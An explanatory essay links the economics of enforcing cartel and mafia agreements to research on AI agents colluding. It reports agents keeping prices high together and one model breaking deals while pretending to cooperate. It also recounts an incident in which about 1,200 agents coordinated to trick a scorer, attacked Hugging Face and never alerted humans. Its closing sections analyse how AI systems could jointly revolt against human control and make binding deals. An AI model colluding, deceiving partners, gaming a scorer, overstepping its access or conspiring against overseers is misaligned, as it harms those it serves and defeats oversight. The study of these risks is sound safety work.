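Several members of the same family can qualify under the Italian law, so a member doesn't have to be the first to confess. They still have reason to hurry, because information is worth less after someone else has provided it. Italian judges require other evidence to support an accomplice's word, and a second collaborator can supply it. One confession can lead to others because it raises the chance of conviction for everyone the witness can implicate.

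The US Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) of 1970 pressures members to talk mainly by increasing the punishment they risk if they stay silent. The law bans running an organization through a pattern of crimes, meaning at least two from a long list within ten years. Prosecutors can try a boss alongside his men for crimes he approved but didn't carry out. Each count carries up to 20 years in prison, or life if one of the underlying crimes carries a life sentence. RICO doesn't offer informers anything in return, so prosecutors bargain with them separately. The witness protection program, which Congress authorized in the same package of laws, makes it safer for them to accept a deal.

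In the Commission trial of 1986, prosecutors used RICO to treat the American Mafia's Commission as itself a criminal organization. One of its businesses was a cartel of New York concrete firms. The Commission chose the winners of contracts worth more than $2 million and took 2 percent of the price. In November the jury convicted all eight defendants, including the men prosecutors identified as the bosses of three of the city's five families. Seven of the eight received 100 years in prison.

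Most of the evidence in the Commission trial came from hidden microphones, although Angelo Lonardo, a former deputy boss from Cleveland who was already serving a life sentence, testified about how the Commission worked. The trial is therefore better evidence of the penalties that give members a reason to testify than of the testimony itself. Five years later Salvatore Gravano, John Gotti's deputy, agreed to testify against him. Gravano admitted a part in 19 murders and received five years in prison, while Gotti received life.

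### Why success can look like failure

It is hard to tell from the number of convictions whether leniency reduces price fixing, because nobody can count the cartels that stay hidden. If there are 100 cartels and the authorities find 10 percent of them, they find ten. If a new policy halves the number of cartels and doubles the chance of finding each one, they still find ten.

Harrington and Chang (2009), in *Modeling the Birth and Death of Cartels*, suggest looking at how long discovered cartels had lasted. Suppose half had lasted two years and half ten, for an average of six. A tougher policy makes the less stable cartels collapse at once, before anyone finds them. The authorities then discover only the more stable ones, so the average rises to ten years even though fewer cartels exist. Over time, the greater risk of discovery shortens the lives of the more stable cartels too, perhaps to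 seven years, and the average falls.

Leniency complicates this prediction because it also lowers penalties. If a cartel of four firms collapses and all four rush to report it, each has a one-in-four chance of immunity, so on average each pays three quarters of the fine. That makes it slightly cheaper to start a cartel. Leniency still reduced the number of cartels in every version of the model that Harrington and Chang simulated. The average life of discovered cartels rose at first, but in the long run it could rise or fall.

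### What the American and European cases show

*Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) examined 20 years of US indictments. Cartel discoveries peaked after the 1993 reform and then fell, as they would if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* (Connor, 2011) reports Miller's estimate that the detection rate rose by 62 percent. The rate itself is much less certain, because the older figure of about 15 percent a year may overstate the chance of getting caught, as explained earlier.

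Levenstein and Suslow's *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (2015), which covers a longer period, found no significant link between the 1993 reform and the risk that a cartel would break up. It drew on 524 cartels that the Department of Justice prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, of which 247 had enough information to analyze. Fewer new cartels seemed to form after the reform, but the drop was not statistically significant.

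These results don't clearly contradict Miller's, because prosecutors changed their targets. In the 1970s and 1980s they broke up many local cartels of small firms, for example in highway construction. After 1993 they more often pursued large international ones. A comparison across the whole period therefore mixes the effect of leniency with the effect of this change in targets. Levenstein and Suslow also had no information about why each cartel ended.

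Borrell, García and colleagues (2024) had a better comparison group in *Short and Long Run Effects of Leniency Programs on Cartel Stability*. The European Union introduced leniency in 1996, but Spain did not offer it to purely national cartels until 2008, so Spanish cases from the years between help show what would have happened without it. Using 227 cases, they found that the average life of discovered cartels rose by about 98 percent in the short run and fell by about 57 percent in the long run.

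This is the pattern Harrington and Chang predicted, but the way the cases are grouped may exaggerate it. The short-run group consists of cartels that were already running when leniency began. Cartels running on any given date tend to be long-lived, because a ten-year cartel covers more dates than a two-year one. The long-run group is biased toward shorter cartels, because a Spanish cartel that began after the 2008 program and appears in data ending in 2018 can't have lasted much more than ten years. Comparing two jurisdictions doesn't by itself remove either bias.

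*Evaluating Leniency with Missing Information on Undetected Cartels* (Zhou, 2011) found the same rise and fall using different statistical methods. But only five of its 126 European cartels formed after the EU made immunity automatic in 2002, so the long-run result relies heavily on American cases.

Firms may also be confessing to crimes that the authorities were about to uncover. The economists Leslie Marx, Claudio Mezzetti and Robert Marshall estimated that 80 to 90 percent of American leniency applications came after an investigation had begun. That fits the smugglers' example, in which a suspect becomes more likely to talk as the evidence against him grows. It also suggests that leniency helps prosecutors complete existing cases more than it helps them discover new ones.

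### Can a cartel use leniency to punish cheats?

Leniency might help a cartel by giving its members a new way to punish one another. Suppose each firm would be fined $100 million if the authorities discovered the cartel, and a firm can make an extra $30 million by cheating. Without leniency, the others can hardly threaten to report the cheat, since they would each pay $100 million too. If the first firm to report pays only $40 million, the threat becomes believable. Once cheating has destroyed trust, every firm would rather report and pay $40 million than wait for another firm to report and pay $100 million. A firm that cheats can then expect to lose at least $10 million, the $40 million fine minus the $30 million gain. As Levenstein and Suslow note, the economist Giancarlo Spagnolo has shown that partial amnesty can make collusion easier in this way.

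The usual reply is that the reward for reporting should be larger. With full immunity, a firm can cut its price and report the cartel on the same day. It keeps the $30 million and pays no fine, while the firms it cheated pay $100 million each. The other firms' threat to report a cheat then works only if the cheat doesn't report first.

Laboratory experiments give some support to both sides. In Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues' *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, leniency prevented more cartels from forming but made the surviving ones more stable, apparently because participants expected harsher competition after somebody cheated. When whistleblowers could earn a reward on top of immunity, they reported cartels systematically and prices fell.

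*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence*, another experiment by Le Coq, Spagnolo and colleagues, tested whether people avoid cartels because they fear the authorities or because they fear each other. When the first participant to report received immunity, a high fine strongly discouraged cartels even if the authorities had no chance of discovering one themselves, apparently mainly because participants distrusted each other. Without that immunity, the chance of detection mattered more, and participants used low fines to punish those who had cheated them.

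The smugglers' example gives a similar result. If the prosecutor cannot get a conviction without a confession, a smuggler should still confess once he thinks his partner is more than 60 percent likely to do so. But participants in a laboratory have nothing to fear from the people they report, so the experiment's results apply better to sales managers in cartels than to mafiosi.

### Did the Italian law weaken the Mafia?

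*Accomplice Witnesses and Organized Crime* (Acconcia, Immordino and colleagues, 2014) points out that an amnesty affects recruitment as well as loyalty. A soldier who can trade his boss's secrets for freedom is more dangerous to the boss. But he also risks less by joining, so the boss can hire him for less money. In the paper's model, a well-chosen amnesty still reduces crime and makes the boss more likely to go to prison. The terms need to be more generous where courts are ineffective, officials are corrupt or members are very loyal to one another, as in the 'Ndrangheta, which has produced few collaborators.

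Acconcia and colleagues then compared Italian data from before and after 1991. The program appeared to discourage crime and help prosecutors, and its success depended on how efficient the courts were. This makes sense, because a soldier who expects his trial to collapse has little reason to bargain. By 1996 the state was protecting more than 1,200 collaborators.

However, the law's effect is hard to measure separately. The Mafia murdered Falcone and his colleague Paolo Borsellino in 1992, and the government responded by sending troops to Sicily and isolating convicted bosses in prison. Mafiosi who confessed in those years may have been reacting to the new prison regime as much as to the offer of a shorter sentence.

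Rewards can also encourage witnesses to lie. Vincenzo Scarantino, a small-time criminal, falsely confessed to a part in Borsellino's murder and accused others. Several innocent men received life sentences, and the courts cleared them only after the mafioso Gaspare Spatuzza began cooperating in 2008. Italy's requirement for supporting evidence reduces this risk but evidently doesn't remove it.

### How groups protect themselves

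Mafia families often pay their imprisoned members' lawyers and support their wives and children. Suppose this help makes a year in prison only 80 percent as bad for a smuggler, and he loses it if he confesses. If p is the probability that his partner talks, staying silent is then as bad for him as 1.6 + 6.4p years in prison without help, while confessing is still as bad as 3 + 5p years. He should stay silent unless he is certain that his partner will talk. The group needs a steady income to provide this help, so the police can weaken members' incentive to stay silent by seizing its money, even if they arrest nobody else.

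Threats can have the same effect. If fear of revenge makes informing as bad for the smuggler as five years in prison instead of three, he should again stay silent unless he is certain of betrayal. Witness protection is meant to reduce that fear, but the state has to protect everyone the witness loves, and it sometimes fails.

In November 1993 mafiosi kidnapped 12-year-old Giuseppe Di Matteo, whose father had begun to describe Falcone's murder to the authorities. They held the boy for more than two years and then strangled him, but his father kept cooperating. Giovanni Brusca, who ordered the boy's killing and had set off the bomb that killed Falcone, also began cooperating after his arrest in 1996. His release in 2021 outraged many Italians, although his testimony had helped convict other mafiosi.

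A group can also limit what each member knows. Members of New York's Genovese family were not supposed to say the name of their boss, Vincent Gigante, so they touched their chins instead. Anthony Salerno received a 100-year sentence in the Commission trial as the family's boss, but former members later testified that he had been a front for Gigante. In Sicily, after the confessions of the 1980s, bosses began to hide some new members' identities from other families. This protects the recruits from informers but makes it harder for mafiosi to check whether a stranger is a member.

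The economists Mariagiovanna Baccara and Heski Bar-Isaac study this trade-off in *How to Organize Crime* (2008). In their model, members can give one another damaging information about themselves as a guarantee that they won't cheat. But if the police catch a member who holds such information, they also catch the people it concerns.

Suppose a group has ten members and the police have a 10 percent chance of finding each one directly. If the members know nothing about one another, each member's risk stays at 10 percent, but nobody can punish a cheat. If they form five pairs and exchange information only within each pair, the risk rises to 19 percent. If everyone knows about everyone, it rises to 65 percent, because a single arrest exposes the whole group.

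The group can instead give all the information to one boss. If the police have only a 2 percent chance of finding him, each of the other nine faces a risk of about 12 percent, and the boss can punish any of them. Baccara and Bar-Isaac find that the best structure is often either a set of separate pairs or a single well-hidden boss.

A group with a well-hidden boss is safe only as long as he stays silent, and his subordinates have little power to make him do so. Joseph Massino, the head of New York's Bonanno family, guarded against microphones and told his men never to say his name. After a jury convicted him of murder in 2004 and he faced a possible death sentence in another case, he began cooperating with prosecutors and secretly recorded his replacement.

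## When AI agents collude, does anything enforce the collusion?

The criminals and firms in the earlier sections kept many of their agreements because somebody could punish them for cheating. AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on their own, sometimes cooperate against the interests or instructions of the people they serve. Researchers call this AI collusion. In several experiments agents have kept prices high together, but it is harder to tell whether an agent that stopped cooperating would be punished.

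### Why a high price doesn't prove a cartel

Suppose two agents sell a product that costs them $1. In a simulated market that researchers often use, competing sellers would charge about $1.47 and a monopolist about $1.92. If both agents charge $1.90, each may be keeping its price up because the other would punish a cut, or they may have misjudged the market. Researchers usually give the first explanation, according to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). For *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) tested a small language model with no training in this game. It charged the equivalent of more than $7 and earned about an eighth of what competing sellers would.

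Past prices alone don't show whether sellers enforce collusion by punishing price cuts. In this market, a seller that maximizes only today's profit will still lower its price by 29 to 44 cents for every dollar a rival cuts. The two prices then move together although neither seller is punishing the other. When Tran and Yu told a model that only the current period counted, its prices still showed a pattern that researchers in an earlier study had interpreted as evidence of punishment.

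Tran and Yu solved this problem by forcing an agent to cheat. They copied a running market, made one agent in the copy cut its price for a single period, and let both versions continue with the same random draws. Suppose both agents were charging $1.81 and the cheating agent drops to $1.63. A rival that matches the cut will charge $1.63 in the next period of the copy but still $1.81 in the original. Tran and Yu call the high price enforced if the rival responds more strongly than a seller that never punishes, and if the cut leaves the cheating agent worse off. Historians still disagree about the price wars of the 1880s railroad cartels because nobody could run this test on them.

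### Simple programs that punish

The first agents they tested were Q-learning programs, which track how profitable each price has been in each situation and gradually settle on the best. When one program cut its price, its rival cut by 1.3 times as much in the next period, and the program that cut first lost money. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) describes a similar punishment that lasted one period. Prices then climbed back as the two programs repeatedly matched each other at slightly higher levels.

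The same kind of program produced a cartel-like result in a simulated financial market without punishment. Traders there can profit together by placing smaller orders, and the programs went 86 percent of the way from competition to a full cartel. But when Tran and Yu forced one program to trade more aggressively, it gained, and its rival did not respond. Random noise had made large orders look worse than they were, so the programs had stopped trying them.

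*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) cites an earlier study showing that a rival's retaliation can make one price cut unprofitable even when the two programs have no stable agreement. To confirm that an agreement is stable, a researcher would have to test every possible way of cheating, which is practical with two prices but not with fifteen. Tran and Yu tested a few sizes of cut, so their results show only whether those cuts would be profitable.

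### What language models learned from their rivals

Tran and Yu also trained small language models to play the pricing game, and what the models learned depended on whom they played against.

| Trained against | Price when paired with a copy | Response to a 10 percent cut | Is a high price enforced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | About $1.50 | None | There is no high price to enforce |
| A rival that copies its last price | About $2 | None | No, in all three runs |
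| A rival that often cheats | About $2 in the main run | Matches it in full | Yes, in four of nine runs |

Models that trained against themselves learned to charge about 50 cents above cost, whatever the other seller did. Those that trained against a rival that copied their last price learned that cutting their price would lose them money, so they kept it high. But they never learned to retaliate, so when two of them met, each kept its price high to avoid a punishment that the other would not have carried out.

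The cheating rival undercut the monopoly price by 10 to 25 percent in about half of all periods, and only a costly price war would make it stop for a while. The models learned to match its price cuts but never learned to respond with a price war. Matching was enough to enforce a high price between two copies of a model in four of the nine runs, two of them narrowly. With so few runs, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 79 percent. In two other runs, the copies undercut each other until they were in a price war.

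Even the successful pairs tolerated minor cheating. They were charging $2, slightly more than the price that would maximize their combined profit, so a seller that cut to $1.90 gained even if the other matched it. Cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable, while cuts of 20 percent lost money.

The models probably failed to learn the price war because they hardly ever tried it. In each run, they had about 40,000 chances to respond to a cheat and fought a war in only 5 to 23 of them. When Tran and Yu forced a war in one response out of ten, the models learned it, but most used it only in situations similar to those where it had been forced. Q-learning programs, which try every price, discovered the war in 49 of 50 runs, though they needed about 30 times as much experience. Language models might also discover it with much longer training.

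Of nine pricing agents that received only written instructions, just one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, punished rivals for cutting prices. It did so by matching the cut, and it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 percent of its responses. Some of the other models also mentioned them, in up to 16 percent of responses, but never retaliated. An agent's statements about punishment are therefore poor evidence of what it will do. OpenAI has since released several more models, which may behave differently.

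### Agreements in words

Agents that can message each other can discuss a common price directly instead of inferring one from each other's behavior. In the simulated auctions of *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, agents had a chat channel and instructions to maximize profit, but no suggestion that they coordinate. Agents built on models from several companies proposed minimum prices and took turns winning. The paper describes the price floors as enforced, but the experiment never made an agent cheat to test this, and another AI model judged how collusive each game was.

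AI agents may break such a promise, as one did in a contest run by the AI safety company Andon Labs. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that three models managed competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it charged $2.14, giving up one cent a bottle for a chance to take most of its rivals' customers.

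Another contestant, Claude Opus 5, broke 11 agreements while pretending to cooperate, according to Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Its rivals apparently kept making deals with it after it cheated, unless the broken agreements came from separate runs.

AI agents are often willing to join a scheme even when told it is unfair. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered players in two games a private channel or a secret hint to share with one partner, and told them this was unfair to the others. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98 percent of the time. The other two always refused, but often accepted the same tools when the offer didn't mention unfairness. This is good evidence that agents will join an alliance, but it doesn't show that they would stay loyal to a partner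 when betrayal would benefit them more.

### Collusion that outlives its reward

Some collusion lasts even when the agents have nothing left to gain from it. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) used a game in which two agents check each other's work. The rules let an agent accept its partner's work only after reading a complete record of how the partner did it. The record never fits into the short messages the agents can send, so an honest agent has to reject everything. But agents earn points for judging the work correctly, and most of it is correct, so accepting usually earns more points. Cahyono counted a round as collusive if both agents accepted.

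He saved the histories of 45 pairs of agents that had begun to collude, 15 for each of three models, and resumed them under different conditions in 1,325 runs. The table shows the share of later rounds in which both agents still accepted.

| Change after collusion had begun | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The agents learn that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
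| Each improper acceptance costs 10 points | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stop and a new agent replaces one partner | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards stop and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty was a weak test, because an agent earned 10 points for correctly accepting good work and the fine only canceled those points. Ending the rewards was more informative, because most pairs kept breaking the rule after it stopped earning them points.

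Replacing one partner ended joint acceptance only because the newcomer followed the rule. The remaining colluder still accepted the newcomer's work in 73, 99 and 56 percent of its verdicts, depending on the model. If rewards continued, the newcomer often began accepting too. Collusion resumed within five rounds in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, all of the DeepSeek runs and 13 of the 15 Gemini runs. When the newcomer was a different model, collusion resumed in 69 of 90 runs.

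The collusion looks more like a habit than a policed agreement. A dealer who pays his supplier to get another package has no reason to keep paying once the supplier is gone, but the remaining colluders carried on without their partners or a reward. They may not have realized that the newcomer was rejecting their work, since they no longer received feedback. But GPT-6-Luna accepted work just as often when Cahyono told it that a new agent had replaced its partner.

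The habit of colluding seems to depend on what the agents remember. In a small test with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono let each agent remember only its last five rounds. The pair kept colluding for a while without a reward, but the collusion faded as the rewarded rounds dropped out of memory.

The agents showed little loyalty to each other either. An auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether the complete record had arrived, and warned that their partner would lose 10 points if they truthfully answered "no". They told the truth all 60 times. When Cahyono told colluding pairs that complete records would now fit in their messages, and then planted faulty work, the pairs wrongly accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases.

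The game can't show whether these agents would enforce an agreement that needed enforcing, because neither could gain by betraying the other. The game also covers only one kind of misconduct. Cahyono tried to repeat the experiment with price fixing, but new agents had no habit of competing, so he had no baseline to compare collusion with.

### The July 2026 incident

The largest known case of AI collusion happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test that each was meant to work on alone. Many received tasks that were impossible to complete by permitted means, and some of these agents found a way to leave messages for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt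 is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

Between July 8 and July 13, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. Most wanted to trick the automated scorer they thought would judge their work. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but would give the others useful information. Coordinating agents appointed recruiters to look for volunteers that had nearly used up their allotted computing time. One agent promised to take part, then tried to delay by two hours. Another told it that it had already spoiled its own score and that the result would save hundreds of others, and ended with "please honor commit". The reluctant agent decided to go ahead, though the investigators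 aren't certain that it did.

The agents also made up rules for sharing work. An agent could post a "hold" to stop others from changing something, or a "veto" to block a plan. One agent that wanted to replace a teammate's missing file announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced it, and the teammate later thanked it. But other agents ignored holds, and one gave the rest only about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages in a way others could verify. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

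### What held the group together?

Punishment doesn't seem to have played much part. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues describe, recruiters appealed to promises and to the good of the group, and didn't threaten to punish agents who refused. The investigators found only a few explicit exchanges of favors, and agents usually shared discoveries without asking for anything back.

The threat of losing future business can't explain the volunteers either. By the reasoning in the first section, agents near the end of their run should have been the least willing to help, since nobody could reward or punish them afterward. But the recruiters wanted these agents, and some of them agreed.

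A simpler explanation is that the agents had little to disagree about. A general way to trick the scorer would have helped almost every agent that had an impossible task, so agents who worked for the group also helped themselves. They could still have left the hard work to others, but the investigators noticed no such free-riding.

Many volunteers also had little to lose. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2 percent chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up an expected 0.02 passes and adds an expected 3 passes to the group. If it values another agent's success even 1 percent as much as its own, it should volunteer. A purely selfish agent wouldn't, so this explanation works only if agents care somewhat about the others. Many agents wrote that they wanted to help their "peers".

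That concern could have come from the agents' similarity or from their training. About 95 percent of them were copies of one internal OpenAI model, which may have helped them understand and trust one another. An OpenAI researcher said that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, so these agents may have treated a request on the board like an instruction from a teammate. The investigation did not cover training, and the investigators couldn't run the main model themselves to test either idea.

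The group also didn't need a rule of silence. In the roughly 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none did. Some agents thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. Nobody had offered them a reward for informing, so their silence is weak evidence of how they would have responded to one.

The evidence about motives is weak. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. About 5 percent of the agents in the incident were copies of that model, and the investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, it labeled 97 as wanting information about the scorer and 21 as mentioning helping others or returning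 favors, but the investigators didn't check these labels closely. The labels also depend on what agents wrote, which was a poor guide to behavior in Tran and Yu's markets. Nobody could rerun the incident with an agent that used the group's discoveries and gave nothing back, to see whether the others would have excluded it.

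## Where does the comparison between criminals and AI systems fail?

The comparison rests on an argument with three premises.

1. AI systems that conspired against human institutions could not ask those institutions to enforce their deals.
2. Criminals are in the same position, because no court will enforce an illegal agreement.
3. Groups in this position keep or break their agreements for similar reasons, whoever their members are.

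If all three premises are true, the methods and failures of criminals are a guide to what AI systems would do. Few people would dispute the first two, although AI systems might get some help from the courts by hiding a deal inside an ordinary contract between companies. The third is doubtful. One argument for it is that the condition for a self-enforcing agreement involves only payoffs and the value of the future, and already covers pirates, manufacturers and oil states, which have little else in common.

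### Would AI systems with different aims take the same side?

Some people hope to control powerful AI systems by setting them against one another. If the systems' aims conflict with human aims, they probably conflict with each other too, so each system might report the others.

In Mexico, the Zetas and the Beltrán Leyvas became allies after years as enemies, which is a warning against relying on differing aims to keep AI systems from cooperating. Suppose humans control resources worth 100, and two AI systems get 10 each under human control. If they revolt together, they have an even chance of winning everything and otherwise get nothing. If they split the winnings equally, each can expect 25 on average, so each prefers the revolt even if it cares nothing for the other's aims. AI systems may also be able to bargain with each other much faster than with people.

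But the same calculation can lead an AI system to refuse to join, if it shares some human aims and gets 30 under human control. Colonial powers could often negotiate with each other more easily than with the people they colonized, yet they fought each other repeatedly, and some local groups gained by siding with one of them. A conspiracy also needs members that can communicate and remember, so a system that forgets each request after handling it is poorly suited to one.

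### What could an AI system lose?

A mafioso can threaten a debtor with injury, death or harm to his relatives. An AI system has no body or family, and it isn't clear that being shut down would matter to it. But a system with an aim that extends beyond its current task could still be threatened with losing money, computing time or the chance to keep pursuing that aim.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists penalties that an overseer could impose on colluding agents, including lower scores in training, the loss of tools or communication channels, and temporary or permanent exclusion. Colluding agents could use some of these against each other. An agent could refuse to deal with one that cheats, or report it so that its developer retrains it. The threat of a report would work like the damaging secrets that criminals exchange.

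A penalty in training is different from a fine. A company that pays a fine still wants money, but may decide that cheating is a bad way to get it. Training can change what an AI system does without giving it anything to fear. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation in which pricing programs colluded less as the penalty for above-average prices increased, and almost stopped when the penalty was large. This is evidence that programs can learn from penalties during training, but not that a finished model would keep a promise to avoid a penalty.

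A defender of the comparison can reply that companies don't feel pain either, yet the prospect of losing profits has held some cartels together for years. This is a good reply for AI systems with lasting aims. But an agent that cares only about today's task has no future business to lose, so, like a dealer making his last deal, it has no such reason to keep an agreement.

### Who answers for a broken promise?

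Reputation deters cheating only if others can recognize the cheater later. Idowu and colleagues point out that if an overseer punishes "Model A", a developer might escape the penalty by releasing "Model A.1", with 1 percent of the parameters changed. But if its partners refused to trust newcomers, the new model would have to rebuild its reputation, like a cryptomarket seller who changes his name.

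Copying also makes hostages less useful for enforcing agreements. When King Stephen threatened to kill John Marshal's son, whom he held hostage, Marshal replied that he could make more sons. An AI system with a backup could replace a captured copy with an identical one.

An AI system that means to keep a promise may change before the promise falls due. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an If Anyone Builds It essay mainly about deals between humans and AI, argues that a weak system can't bind the more capable one it later becomes. The same problem would arise between two AI systems. Mexican traffickers face a similar problem when a boss's successor refuses to honor his debts, but they can see that they are dealing with a different man, while a change in an AI system may not be visible.

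Having many copies of an AI system might make its promises safer to rely on in one respect. Suppose one of a thousand copies gains 100 by cheating, and partners who can't tell the copies apart then stop dealing with all of them. If each copy loses 1, the group is 900 worse off. The group therefore has reason to control its members, as does a California prison group that must answer for its members' debts. But the copy that cheated is still 99 better off, so the group's loss deters cheating only if the copies care about one another or can restrain one another.

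### Programs that read each other

Criminals have to guess what their partners intend. Two computer programs could instead read each other's code before deciding what to do. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives an example that needs only two lines:

> If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate.
> Otherwise, cheat.

Suppose each player earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, while a lone cheat earns 5 and its victim nothing. If both players submit a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, each earns 3. A player who submits anything else will face a program that cheats, and can earn at most 1. Neither can gain by changing programs, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a program equilibrium. The players need no future dealings and no one to punish them. He also proved that, for any number of players, suitable programs can support any outcome that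 gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others were trying to keep its earnings as low as possible.

A trivial change can stop the two-line program from cooperating. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding a comment to one copy would make the other cheat, even though the comment doesn't change how the program works. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), which credits two earlier writers with the basic idea, each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate with it, instead of comparing texts, and cooperates if it finds one.

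Two such programs can cooperate even though each seems to be waiting for the other, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a system can prove that a proof of some statement would guarantee that the statement is true, it can prove the statement. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate. If this statement had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so by the theorem a proof exists. Programs that search far enough will find it, even if their code differs.

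Agreements between AI systems could be much stronger than agreements between criminals. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that two superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people) could make binding agreements by reading each other's minds, but that humans could not take part.

However, Tennenholtz's players give their programs to a shared computer that runs them unchanged, while a conspirator might show its partner one program and run another. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where both players can always swap in a program that does what they like but looks the same to the other. It proves that, leaving aside players who choose programs at random, reading code then adds no stable outcome that the ordinary game lacked, so both players in the example above would cheat.

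Partial knowledge of an opponent may still be enough for cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated eight simple programs that received uncertain information about which opponent they faced. In one version, a program cooperated if it was at least 80 percent confident that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the information removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity, the only stable outcome was mutual cheating. At 48 percent, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50 percent confidence needed far less information, while those that required certainty had to know exactly which opponent they faced.

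The sharp threshold depends partly on an unsolved question about the length of certain proofs. If the assumed answer is wrong, full cooperation still appears when the programs have a lot of information about each other, but not at a single threshold. The programs are also simplified models, and Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge a large gap between them and neural networks.

### Why a neural network is harder to check

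A neural network's behavior depends on billions of numbers and on the instructions it receives. No line of code sets when it will cooperate, and two identical networks may act differently if their instructions differ.

Researchers who study the numbers inside neural networks have become less ambitious. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand networks fully toward safety work that could help within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A superintelligence might read networks much better than these researchers can, but no experiments so far support that prediction.

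Before making a deal, an AI system could test its partner on thousands of sample situations, which a criminal can't do. But a partner that can tell a test from a real deal can behave well in every test and then cheat in the deal.

The system must also be able to identify the model it is dealing with. According to *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), a customer who pays for a 70-billion-parameter model can't tell from the answers alone that a company has substituted a 7-billion-parameter one if the smaller model answers their questions well.

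Special chips can certify what they are running, but *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) objects that the customer must then trust the chip maker instead. A mathematical proof avoids that problem but is slow to produce. In an earlier system that Song cites, producing the proof took 71 to 93 times as long as the model needed to process the prompt. Song's own system checks a random sample of the computation. At its default settings, a company could replace just under half of the words and word fragments in every answer and still pass. The check can therefore catch a company that secretly uses a cheaper model throughout, but it would not reassure a conspirator who fears a single treacherous message.

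AI systems might get around these difficulties by writing a short program to carry out their deal. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) found that language models can write programs that read an opponent's code and adapt to it. The deal program could hold payments in escrow, but it couldn't stop either system from cheating in ways the program didn't control.

### Copies may have nothing to enforce

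Copies of one AI system may share the same aims, in which case they gain nothing by cheating each other. In the game above, suppose a system values its partner's earnings at a fraction *w* of its own. With a cooperative partner, cooperating is then worth 3 + 3*w* to it and cheating is worth 5, so it cooperates if *w* is at least two thirds. Copies that fully share their aims have a *w* of 1, so they cooperate.

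Even a selfish copy might cooperate if it expected the other copy to reason as it does. It would then see only two possible results, 3 each or 1 each. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether this reasoning is sound. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) extends the idea to partners that are similar but not identical.

The comparison with criminals is weakest for copies of one AI model, which may share the same goals. Pirates' articles, mafia hearings and price wars all restrain people who would otherwise gain by cheating. The 'Ndrangheta, which is built on family ties, comes closest to a group of copies, but even brothers want different things. The OpenAI agents of July 2026, nearly all copies of one model, cooperated with little sign of threats.

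However, copies of the same AI system can have conflicting aims. Two copies are rivals if each tries to maximize its own score, or if they faithfully serve competing companies. They would then have the same incentive to cheat as any other pair, unless their similarity was enough to prevent cheating.

### Who would protect the winnings?

Criminals usually expect the state to outlast their deals, so they keep needing partners who will help them avoid it, and no single success decides everything they stand to gain. If AI systems overthrew human institutions, they would lose their common opponent and have a vast prize to divide, with nobody to stop the strongest from taking it all.

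Suppose two AI systems win resources worth 100 after agreeing to split them equally. The stronger system would have a 70 percent chance of winning a fight for everything, and each side would use up resources worth 10 in the fight. The stronger system can then expect 60 from fighting, which is more than its share of 50, so the agreement fails. The weaker system can expect 20. A split of 70 to 30 would be self-enforcing, because both would do worse by fighting.

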